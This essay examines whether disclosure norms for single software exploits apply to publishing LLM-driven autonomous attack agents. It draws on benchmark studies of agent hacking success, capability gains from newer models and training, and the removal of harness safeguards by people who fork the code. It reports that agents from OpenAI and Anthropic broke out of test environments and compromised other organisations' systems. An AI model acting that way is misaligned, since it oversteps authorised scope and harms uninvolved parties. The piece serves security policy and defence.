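# Publishing autonomous attack agents: how disclosure norms for single exploits apply and where they fail

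## Exploits, exploit frameworks and attack agents

An autonomous attack agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out the steps of breaking into a computer system. Academic groups have built such agents since 2023 to automate security testing, and many have published the code. In July 2026 a developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published the code of ARTEX, an agent meant for authorised security tests. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by Cisco's threat research group Talos, reports that intruders were also using it within weeks.

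Before publishing code that exploits a software flaw, security researchers customarily tell the software's maker privately and allow a set time for a repair. This custom, called coordinated disclosure, developed for single exploits, each aimed at one flaw in one product. It is not obvious how it applies to publishing a program like ARTEX.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, an entry in the disclosure guide of a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the cause can be a programming error, a configuration choice or an unplanned interaction between systems. The consequences range from a stranger reading private data to physical damage and injury. Official usage can be broader. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from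 the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions, many of which also include weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures, which a software vendor cannot repair for its customers.

An exploit is code, or a written procedure, that makes use of one particular vulnerability. Researchers call exploit code that only demonstrates that the flaw exists proof-of-concept code. A published exploit usually contains little more than the code and perhaps a note on which versions of the product are affected. The user must find a vulnerable target and know enough to run the code against it, which can mean adapting the code first. The exploit has a single effect, such as revealing a protected file or giving the user control of one machine, and the user must carry out any further steps of the intrusion.

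A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. CERT/CC distinguishes between a product and an instance of it. Windows 10 may contain a flaw that doesn't affect a particular server running it, because of how the owner set up that server. The vendor writes one patch for the product, and owners then have to install it on their own machines. An exploit therefore loses its value slowly, and may keep some of it for years on neglected machines, but a single identifiable party, the vendor, can start the process by releasing a patch.

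Some vulnerabilities don't fit this pattern. CERT/CC notes that the operator of a misconfigured router or a faulty website can often fix it immediately, and in many such cases no public disclosure follows.

### Penetration testing and exploit frameworks

Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes it from vulnerability assessment, a mostly automatic check that does not exploit the weaknesses it finds. A penetration tester explores the system, largely by hand, and tries to exploit a real flaw. A criminal does much the same, but without the owner's consent. Software cannot reliably check for that consent, so nearly every penetration testing tool is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm.

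An exploit framework is a toolkit that packages many known exploits for a human operator to choose and run. The best known is Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003 and which the security company Rapid7 has owned since 2009. It contains more than 2,000 exploits, along with scanners and payloads. A payload is the code that runs on the target once an exploit has worked. Operators can combine exploits and payloads freely, so someone writing a new exploit does not have to write everything else from scratch.

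The operator still has to search for the right module (a piece of software for one task), then configure and run it, according to Rapid7's *Modules*, part of the product's documentation. The operator can search by platform, author or CVE number, the identifier that a public catalogue assigns to a known vulnerability. So the operator needs to know what the target is running and which flaw might apply, and then has to judge what to do with the result. A module performs only its one task, and running it again mostly gives the same outcome.

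Each patch makes individual modules in an exploit framework less useful, but the framework itself stays useful because its maintainers keep adding new ones. Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* describes weekly updates with new modules. Still, an exploit module for a catalogued flaw targets a particular product, usually one with a vendor, so its contributor can follow disclosure norms for that module, whatever one thinks of publishing the whole framework.

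### Attack agents

For an audit of how research papers handle the ethics of such tools, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, needed a working definition. They define an autonomous offensive prototype as a software system in which one or more language models drive a loop of perception and action that "selects and executes offensive actions" against a target. The model reads what the last step returned and chooses the next one. The surrounding program carries it out and hands back the result. The definition counts as offensive actions:

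- reconnaissance, or finding out what the target runs;
- exploitation;
- privilege escalation, which turns limited rights on a machine into greater ones;
- lateral movement from one machine to another;
- exfiltration, the copying of data out of the system;
- anything equivalent to these.

Two choices about what this definition covers matter for publication. Happe and Cito include systems in which a human approves each command, because the software still proposes and executes the attack. That seems right, since approval steps protect an honest operator from accidents, as Happe and colleagues point out, but don't stop a dishonest operator from approving an attack. The audit excludes advisory chatbots, benchmarks and programs that only generate exploits. Exploit generators raise questions of their own, but each exploit they produce targets a particular vulnerability, so the usual disclosure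 norms can cover it.

US agencies call these tools agentic offensive frameworks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples. Its definition is looser than Happe and Cito's, since it covers any framework that is driven by a language model and uses agents to automate stages of an attack.

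A published attack agent consists mostly of prompts that describe a goal and a way of working, plus code that connects a model to security tools. The files need not contain any exploits. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students the methods of penetration testing, whereas building an exploit means writing code against one concrete target. The user adds a target, an objective and, in many cases, the model. The agent then produces a chain of steps that may differ from one run to the next, because a language model does not always answer the same input in the same way.

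### The harness and the model

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the program around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and a developer can publish it without a model. ARTEX is an example. According to Cisco Talos, the operator names a target and an objective, and a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents perform the tasks with security tools, and the framework records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph. Once started, ARTEX needs relatively little from the operator. The operator can also connect tools that Autumn-27 did not supply.

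A model makes all the decisions in that process. ARTEX does not include one and instead connects to whichever model the user chooses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. Some models run only on their developers' servers. Others are open-weight, which means that anyone with enough hardware can download the parameters and run the model privately. A company that hosts a model can limit misuse by monitoring requests and refusing them or closing the account, though determined users sometimes get past such controls. No company has these controls when a user runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

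Autumn-27 published a harness, which each operator combined with models released by other organisations, so in a sense it did not publish a complete attack agent. HexStrike AI's publishers supply even less of the working agent, because their tool plugs into general-purpose programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

Because of the split between harness and model, nobody can say how capable a published harness is without naming the model. This is why Happe and colleagues ask tool authors to state the exact model versions they tested and to test at least two. The split also weakens the author's control. In the same paper, Happe and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a tool-maker builds the best safeguards available, but a user connects the unchanged tool to a newer model that gets around them. They argue that if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the new model's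 abilities, there is little basis for blaming the tool-maker, even though the tool contributed to the harm.

The term "self-improving" can refer to three different things in an attack agent. Swapping in a better model makes the agent more capable without changing the published harness. The agent can also keep notes on what worked and what failed in earlier runs and use them in later tasks. Further training, for example on the results of practice attacks, changes the model's parameters.

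Swapping in a better model hardly counts as self-improvement, since somebody else improved the model. But this is what Happe and Cito mean when they write that an agent's potential harm "grows automatically as foundation models improve". A log such as ARTEX's shared graph counts as learning from earlier runs only if the agent consults it in later tasks.

### Does the difference call for different rules?

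The question for publication is whether releasing an exploit framework or an attack agent calls for rules that releasing one exploit does not.

According to CISA's alert, agentic frameworks add speed and scale to intrusions but do not change the techniques intruders use or the vulnerabilities they target. A sceptic could argue from this that publishing an agent reveals no secret flaw, and that the remedy is still to install patches, reduce what is exposed to the internet, and watch the logs. Academic prototypes are consistent with this view, since only one of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit reported new vulnerabilities.

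Happe and colleagues see a more fundamental difference between attack agents and earlier tools. A traditional tool, they argue, is limited in three ways: one can list its possible actions, its settings and target confine its effects, and the skill it demands keeps the number of users down. Earlier tools broke only one limit at a time, and the others made up for it. Metasploit let many more people use exploits, but its modules came from a curated set and a human still picked the targets. A network scanner can have catastrophic effects on delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people can get near that equipment. An attack agent loosens all three limits at once, so there is little left to compensate.

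This argument rests on concepts and examples, and the paper does not measure how far the compensation fails, which depends largely on how little skill an operator needs. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex intrusions.

The two positions are less opposed than they look. CISA is telling defenders what they will face, and familiar flaws call for familiar defences. Happe and colleagues are asking what a publisher can foresee and whom a publisher can warn. The author of an exploit can contact the vendor and hold the code back until a patch exists. The author of an agent has no such vendor, and the paper calls disclosure for agents "practically infeasible" for that reason. (The flaws that an agent discovers are another matter. There the usual duty to tell the vendor applies, whether a person or a model found them.)

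An agent can also remain useful after a patch, because the patch closes one route into one product and the agent can try another. If a model provider cuts off an operator, the operator may connect a different model. The author cannot recall the files either. Copies of ARTEX stayed in circulation after Autumn-27 removed its repository in October 2026.

| | Exploit | Exploit framework | Attack agent |
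|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | Unpatched installations of the affected product | Every product that its modules cover | Open-ended; depends on the model and the tools |
| Need for operator skill | Enough to find a vulnerable system and run or adapt the code | Enough to choose and configure modules and to decide each next step | Low once the agent is running; the user sets a target and an objective |
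| What ends its usefulness | A patch, as owners install it | Patches retire single modules; new modules replace them | No single patch; loss of every suitable model, or better defences across the board |
| Who could be warned | The vendor | The vendor behind each exploit module | No single vendor; model providers and defenders in general |

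## How a single exploit is disclosed, and which steps fail for an agent

Coordinated disclosure normally has six steps. Someone discovers a vulnerability, reports it privately to the vendor, and keeps it secret during an embargo while the vendor writes a patch. The finder then publishes the details and sometimes releases exploit code. An attack agent's author could adapt some of these steps, but others require a single flaw and someone who can fix it.

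### From private report to published exploit

A finder usually can't tell who else knows about the flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until no further action or notification is needed. The finder normally tells the vendor first, because the vendor can change the product.

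The vulnerability report has to let the vendor reproduce the problem. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a finder who cannot reach the vendor can bring in a coordinator or publish anyway, and vendors often become easier to reach after a flaw or two has been published without their involvement. A coordinator also helps when several companies ship the same flawed component. CERT/CC sends a draft of the public notice to the vendor, the finder and the downstream vendors (companies that build the component into their own products), and then they all publish.

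During the embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. The secrecy may end when the patch comes out, even if nobody publishes the details, because attackers can often work out the flaw from the patch. The security company VulnCheck therefore treats any published patch as a public disclosure under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

Releasing exploit code is a separate decision from disclosing the vulnerability. A finder can tell system owners enough to judge their exposure and still keep the working exploit private, for a few weeks or permanently.

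### Deadlines and the case against waiting

An embargo with no end date lets a vendor put off the patch indefinitely, so many researchers set a deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may disclose earlier or later in special cases, such as active exploitation or a flaw that requires a change to an established standard, and it negotiates dates with vendors where necessary. The period was also 45 days when CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule. VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, but only seven if it finds that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

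Google Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for vulnerabilities, currently publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the previous rule, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team waited 30 days after a patch so that users could install it. If a vendor patched on day 47, the details came out on day 77. The new rule removes this wait, and the publication date no longer depends on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. The exceptions are flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws that are already public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication.

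Silvanovich attributes the change to language models. They make it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same flaw, so a long embargo protects users less than it used to. They also help attackers turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that Project Zero now assumes, as a rough model, that it takes no time. With them, the team has gone from finding a few flaws a year in some products to several a week, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

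Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes. They also worried that engineers would fix the flaws with the tightest deadlines ahead of more serious ones, or that companies unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero chose a gradual schedule because of these objections.

Full disclosure means publishing at once, without waiting for the vendor. Happe (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, traces the practice to the early 2000s, when vendors often delayed disclosure and sometimes threatened to sue researchers. GovTech reported on the argument over CERT/CC's new rule in 2000. At the time, the security site SecurityFocus was already posting exploits in its alerts while still trying to contact the vendor.

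The case for full disclosure is that users are already exposed, and if they know about the flaw, they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. The publicity also puts pressure on the vendor. Deadlines are a compromise that keeps the pressure but gives the vendor some time. The security industry used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", but Happe explains that it dropped the name because it made every other approach sound irresponsible.

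Douglas McKee of Rapid7 makes a similar argument about exploit code in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He says that skilled attackers will write their own exploits anyway, so withholding the code mainly hurts defenders, who can use it to test their controls and have AI tools generate detection rules from it in seconds. McKee admits that unskilled attackers also run published code they don't understand. He opens with a case that seems to count against him, in which attackers used a public exploit for the React2Shell flaw in December 2025 and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. Rapid7 also has a stake in the outcome because it owns Metasploit. Still, the argument is reasonable where defenders can act on the code about as fast as attackers can, which is presumably truer of large companies than of small ones.

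### What publication does to the number of attacks

Attacks on a flaw can increase sharply once it is public. *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces the abstract of a study based on download records from 11 million computers. The researchers searched the records for malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities and checked which files had appeared before the vulnerability was public. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

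Supporters of full disclosure can cite the 312 days during which victims did not know what to defend against, while supporters of waiting can cite the surge in attacks. But 100,000 is the upper end of the range, and attackers had already found all 18 vulnerabilities to be worth exploiting. The number of attacks also doesn't show how many succeeded, which depends on how many owners had installed a patch by then.

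Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used two years of security alerts to compare vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed through paid markets with those disclosed in other ways. Market disclosure did not make exploitation less likely, but exploitation came later and produced fewer alerts overall. A later version of the analysis found a lower risk of exploitation, so the result on likelihood is less certain than the other two. Ransbotham and colleagues also warned that private markets can make a subscription more valuable by increasing the risk to non-subscribers.

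Newer data suggest that attackers are often active before publication. *The internet changes before the advisory drops* reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attack, tracked 147.8 million sessions involving 18 network equipment vendors over 103 days. GreyNoise counted 104 surges in activity, and 68 came before the same vendor disclosed a new vulnerability, with a median lead of 11 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that exploitation of one VMware flaw began 36 days before disclosure.

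GreyNoise matched surges to vendors rather than to specific flaws, so a surge against a vendor's products may not have involved the flaw the vendor later disclosed. Large vendors disclose flaws often, so some matches would happen by chance. GreyNoise reports that its statistical tests rule out chance for the overall pattern, but individual matches remain uncertain.

Together, these studies support timing publication to fit the patch and give little support to indefinite secrecy. They provide less evidence about exploit code, because none of them separates the code's effect from that of the announcement or the patch, which often appear within days of each other.

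### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how work on one flaw stalled and restarted for months. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had serious side effects, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw at the time, and because PHP's own developer had found it, no outside researcher set a deadline.

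That changed on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it later in the month. Silvanovich describes this kind of repeated discovery. The fix became the Foundation's top priority, and the patch came out 71 days after Calif's report. That meets Project Zero's current 90-day deadline but would miss the 60-day deadline that applies from February.

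The embargo held until the last two days. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours spread online and that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Copies of the video kept circulating after it was deleted. Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patch in advance, shipped it before the official release. The Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while everyone else waited for it. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day.

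Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited reports of exploitation to defend the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. Lorenc has some support, because Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). But one attempt is not a successful attack, and an early fix for one company's customers protected no one else. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, considered the process in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the end.

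The mass break-ins that many expected had not happened by 26 October. The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately set up to favour the attack. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, had a far more reliable exploit and did not release it.

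So Project Zero's assumption that attackers exploit a patch immediately was too pessimistic here, at least for large-scale attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the low number of known break-ins, because the alarm led many owners to patch quickly or take their sites offline.

The patch didn't protect everyone. Greig cites a scan that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions too old to receive it, and a Cisco Talos estimate that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never be patched. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new flaw that reopened the same route. Even so, the PHP developers had a specific flaw to fix, and owners of supported versions had a patch to install.

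### Taking an agent through the same steps

Disclosure deadlines exist because a vulnerability puts users at risk before anyone reports it, someone else may find it at any time, and silence leaves users unaware of the danger. The case for full disclosure is much weaker for an attack agent, because the agent is new. If its author never publishes it, nobody has to defend against that particular agent, though other people may build similar ones. The public still has an interest in knowing what such agents can do, but the author can meet much of that interest by publishing a description and test results without the code.

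It is also unclear whom the author should tell in private, because anyone who runs a computer network could be a target. Writing to the vendor of every product the agent might attack would achieve little, since the author often has no new flaw to report. Telling all potential targets would amount to publication. The PHP embargo broke down even though most of the people involved had good reasons to keep it, and an agent's author would have to trust a much larger group.

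A report about an exploit leads to a change in a particular piece of code. Even if an agent's author found the right people to notify, the equivalent request would be for everyone to improve their security by installing patches promptly and watching their networks more closely. That was good advice before the agent existed, and no single organisation can carry it out for all the others.

An embargo is easier to imagine for an agent, since Project Zero's new policy shows that an embargo can end without a patch. An author could announce an agent and publish the code 90 days later. But a deadline pressures a vendor partly because customers will blame the vendor for missing it. No company would face that blame over an agent, and the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

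The difference between a single exploit and an agent matters most when the code is released. Owners can install a patch without seeing the exploit, so a finder can publish a useful warning and withhold the exploit until most owners have patched, when releasing it does much less damage. For an agent, there is no comparable date after which release does much less damage.

These steps are becoming harder to separate for ordinary exploits too. If a model can quickly produce an exploit from a patch, releasing the patch gives attackers much of what releasing the exploit would. Project Zero has responded by shortening the embargo, but it still reports vulnerabilities privately.

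### The argument from three indeterminacies

Happe and colleagues say the problem arises because an agent loosens the three limits at once, which leaves its behaviour, impact and users indeterminate.

They use "indeterminate behaviour" to cover both variation between runs and cases where a model invents a justification for an action after taking it. A reviewer therefore can't reliably predict what an agent will do, and an investigator may not be able to establish afterwards why it did it. Impact is also indeterminate, because an agent may affect systems its operator never chose. During tests of models' hacking abilities, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and compromised systems belonging to other organisations. The third indeterminacy is who can use such tools. Penetration testers used to learn professional ethics during long training, but someone who pays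 for a model by usage can skip both the training and the ethics.

Happe and colleagues conclude that disclosure is practically infeasible. They base this almost entirely on impact, because an agent does not target a concrete vulnerability that its author could report. Unpredictable behaviour and unskilled users do not really support the conclusion, since a human penetration tester is unpredictable too and a vendor only needs a report that it can reproduce.

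The same reasoning applies to many older tools. A fuzzer feeds unusual inputs to software to find faults, and its author can't know in advance which products it will break. The maintainers of an exploit framework such as Metasploit have no single vendor to warn about it either. Happe and colleagues concede that each indeterminacy has precedents. They note that fuzzers are open-ended in what they discover, but their results do nothing by themselves, and running them takes infrastructure that mostly defenders have.

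If disclosure was never feasible for general-purpose tools, then the norm didn't cover such tools even before agents. The three indeterminacies are a reason to worry about that gap. Security researchers could tolerate it while other limits kept the harm down, but those limits may now be weaker. This claim is more modest than "practically infeasible" suggests, but easier to defend. Its strength depends on how much agents have reduced the need for skill and widened the possible damage, which only evidence from actual use can show.

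Two of the three authors had taken a more relaxed view a year earlier. Happe argued in 2025 that harnesses and prompts resemble generic attack tools, and that researchers can release them as they release other security software. In this view, greater autonomy called for safeguards such as human approval but did not justify withholding the tools. Models then improved a great deal, and by 2026 Happe and colleagues thought this progress had weakened a common defence of publication, that the prototypes were too ineffective for criminals to use.

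### What could stand in for the vendor report

It may not be possible to report an agent to a vendor and wait for a patch, but the agent's author can still take precautions before publishing. The most familiar is to report each flaw the agent finds, as Happe and colleagues recommend. The author could also run the agent on test copies of widely used open-source programs before releasing it, report any flaws it finds and wait for the patches. The agent's first users would then have fewer unknown flaws to exploit.

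This covers only what the agent can find with the models available at the time. Criminals who later use the agent to find more flaws won't report them. This also doesn't help with known flaws that owners have left unpatched or systems they have set up badly. Those gaps matter, since CISA found that agents add speed and scale to intrusions without changing which vulnerabilities intruders target.

Vendors also have to read the reports. Happe and colleagues describe what happened at cURL, a small open-source project whose networking tool runs on billions of devices. In 2025 the project received a record number of security reports, but the share that proved valid fell to 5%, from a long-term 15%. In early 2026 it stopped paying for reports. Their quality later improved, but the maintainers were then spending hours a day on good reports. The PHP Foundation says that PHP's security team published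 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October 2026 and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. An author who forwards everything an agent produces without checking it may delay fixes for serious flaws.

Detection guidance is a second option, which Happe recommended in 2025. Companies that analyse attacks often publish the traces an intruder leaves so that others can search their own records for them. Guidance for a single flaw can also be published quickly. Bencherchali, Tait and Erdogan (2026), in *Analytics Story*, published detection rules for the PHP flaws the day after the patch. An agent's author is well placed to write such rules because they have watched the agent run many times.

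However, the detection rules would describe the agent as its author published it. Other people can change the code or connect a different model, and even an unchanged agent may take different steps from one run to the next. Guidance would therefore work best against operators who use the agent unmodified, who are probably also the least skilled. This would still be useful, because a published agent makes the biggest difference to unskilled operators. But a detection rule only flags an attack in progress. Someone still has to respond, and many small organisations have nobody monitoring alerts.

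Happe and colleagues ask for a published safety review that explains which actions the harness refuses, which it cannot prevent because they depend on the model's output, and how other people might modify the harness. Such a review helps a careful buyer or journal editor judge the tool. It also makes the author think about misuse before release, but it does not hinder criminals.

The closest equivalent to a vendor is probably the company that hosts the model. The author can identify this company and send it the harness privately, so that it can act before publication. The company could learn to recognise the harness's requests, then refuse them or check who is sending them. In one respect a block is better than a patch, because it protects every potential target from that company's customers at once, whereas each owner has to install a patch separately.

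An author would have to notify several providers, though, and none of them has to act. A broad block would also stop the authorised testers for whom many authors publish. Happe and colleagues cite providers' own public reports as evidence that users get past the protections. Open-weight models are the larger gap, because an operator who runs one privately sends no requests to any provider, so the author has nobody to notify.

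## How an agent's capability changes after release

A published exploit usually loses value as owners install the patch, but an attack agent can gain value because its harness depends on a model and better models keep appearing. Without the original author's help, users can adopt these models, use more computation on each attack, or train the model further, and anyone with a copy can change the code.

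Gains are not guaranteed. Vendors keep patching the flaws that agents exploit, and a harness that nobody maintains may stop working with newer tools.

### New models in an old harness

Cochise is a small harness for comparing how well different models attack a network. Happe and colleagues report that models released from late 2025 improved its results 16- to 25-fold. They call this an increase in success rates but don't explain the calculation. They more likely compared how many user accounts the agent took over, since a success rate in the usual sense can rise 25-fold only if it starts at 4% or less.

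*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) tests an agent harness on a simulated company network of Windows machines. The agent starts with control of one computer inside the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took over about 16 accounts an hour at $0.11 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took over about 38 an hour at $0.74 each. Each model gained control of the whole network in three of its five runs, though results varied widely between runs.

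Better models may explain only part of the 16- to 25-fold gain. Happe and Cito revised Cochise between its first version and the 2026 release. The test network is also public, and the first Cochise study, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), warned that models might take shortcuts if their training data described the network. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on such descriptions.

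Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* because they connected all 19 models to the same simple harness. They built 300 servers around 30 publicly known vulnerabilities, and each server ran a vulnerable program alongside either one or three secure ones. The agent received only the server's address and some standard security tools. It had three attempts at each server, and an attempt succeeded if the agent gained the ability to run commands on the server.

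Success rates ranged from 10.7% for the weakest model on servers with three secure programs to 69.3% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on servers with one. These rates correlated strongly with the models' scores on a general ability test (0.89 and 0.83 for the two kinds of server). So developers may make an old harness more dangerous by improving their models' general ability, even without training them for hacking.

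Replacing an agent's model with another from the same company can change its success rate substantially. On servers with one secure program, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 18% with a model from June 2024 to 46% with one from September 2025. But ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 scored about 40%, below the 46% of the older version 1.6. This suggests that a newer model isn't always a better attacker, though a difference that small could be chance.

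Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) notes that these figures are not real-world breach rates. Every server had a known way in, and nobody was defending it. But the newest models tested are now a year old, so the top score probably understates what the same harness can do today.

An agent can also become more capable when maintainers update its tools, such as an exploit framework, even if its model and harness stay the same. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw that became public about three months after the model's training data ended. It succeeded because Metasploit already contained a module for that flaw.

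### Extra computation and learning

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker could improve an existing agent by spending less than $36 on eight hours of computing with one H100, a high-end AI chip. In their threat model, the attacker can change both the model and the harness but has no outside help, such as expert advice or a stronger model. The only feedback is what the target returns, including whether an attempt worked.

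The researchers combined a published harness with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and tested the agent on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the tasks with a single attempt at each. Modifications made within the budget raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which implies a score above 80%.

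Some of that gain can come from trying again. If the agent had a 58% chance on every task, a second independent attempt would raise its success rate to 82%, because both attempts would fail 18% of the time (0.42 × 0.42). Real agents gain less from repetition because they solve some puzzles almost every time and others almost never. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts brought diminishing returns, and that having the model revise its instructions after each failure worked better than plain repetition.

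Further training on its own successful runs makes the agent better at new tasks, but extra attempts alone do not. Wei and colleagues ran the agent on 54 practice tasks, kept its 33 successful runs and trained the model on them. The trained model also did better on separate test tasks. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. In another experiment, the model redesigned the harness's workflow and found a better version, although results fluctuated a lot. The researchers published their code.

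These puzzles are easier to practise on than a live system because an agent can restart a puzzle any number of times, whereas a real login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt in such settings. Preparation can still help, but it takes more computation, so a small compute budget helps less.

More recently, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) identified a shift towards self-improvement through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Some researchers already describe their agents as self-evolving, including Fernandes, Lopes and Gonçalves, whose agent SEPTA is cited in Happe and Cito's audit. But there are still few published figures on how much agents gain from their own earlier attacks, and readers can't tell from the label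 "self-evolving" whether the model itself has changed.

Keeping notes may help an agent less than expected. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of PentestGPT, a published attack agent, notes on what they had already examined. The notes lasted for a single run, so the experiment did not test learning from one run to the next. Neither version succeeded more often with the notes, and the older one took nearly three times as long to reason at each step. The notes did not help the newer version because it already remembered its findings without them.

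When the older version got stuck, it often had the information it needed but didn't act on it. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed only three such failures, so the evidence is weak. But if planning is the main limit, a model that plans better may improve an old harness more than better memory would.

Learning across runs also requires a reliable way to recognise success. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) evaluated three penetration testing systems, each with two models, on 20 tasks. The systems reported 132 successes, but manual checks confirmed only 69. An agent learning from those reports would have learned from almost as many false successes as real ones. Hacking often produces clear proof of success, such as access to a protected file, as Wei and colleagues note, but somebody has to make the agent check for it.

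### Changes that other people make

Someone who forks an agent can connect it to different models or tools, change its instructions and remove limits on what it may do. In Cochise, every command passes through the harness, which Happe and Cito consider the natural place for safety checks, but whoever controls a copy also controls those checks. Happe and Cito note in their audit that adversaries can remove or bypass the safeguards in a published prototype.

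Luo and colleagues found that poor tools and poor tool use held back the strongest models more than weak reasoning did. Forking a released agent and giving it better tools might therefore make it more capable, even without a new model.

Changes to an agent can also make it less capable. Lovelace and colleagues at first let the part of PentestGPT that carries out tasks read the new notes. In one run, it spent so many steps on them that it stopped just short of gaining full control of the machine. They then restricted access to the notes.

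The 2024 version of PentestGPT proposed commands for a person to run, but by July 2026 its maintainers had changed it to run them itself. A risk assessment of the 2024 release that assumed a person would carry out each step would not apply to the current version.

Happe and Cito acknowledge that Cochise's short, readable code also helps malicious users. But they argue that these users usually take ready-made tools instead of building their own, so publication mainly benefits researchers and defenders. That is plausible for a bare research program, but once it is published, someone else can turn it into a ready-made tool, and the original author can't prevent this.

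### What a release-day judgement covers

The danger an exploit poses at release is often a reasonable guide to the worst that will follow. A release-day test of an agent doesn't give its author a similar upper limit, because it measures one harness with only one model, one set of tools and one budget.

The author can at least test more than the default set-up. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, which would show what a determined user could do with today's model. The author could also run several generations of models through the harness and look at the trend for some idea of how later models may perform. In their audit, Happe and Cito ask authors to explain how future models could change the likely impact, which few papers do.

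The test also has to be hard enough to show improvement. Both models in the Cochise study took over the whole network in most runs, and Happe and Cito conclude that targets of this difficulty leave little room to measure further progress. An author who tested only on that network might see no difference between a good model and a much better one.

Lawmakers have already considered rules that would cover more than the released version of a model. Wei and colleagues point to SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, which would have covered models that other people had trained further within a set compute limit. A publication norm for agents could similarly be based on what a user could achieve with the harness on a modest budget. It would still need revisiting as models improved. Luo and colleagues, who published their own harness and test data, promised to monitor concerns and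 reserved the right to restrict or remove parts later.

### How much the harness adds

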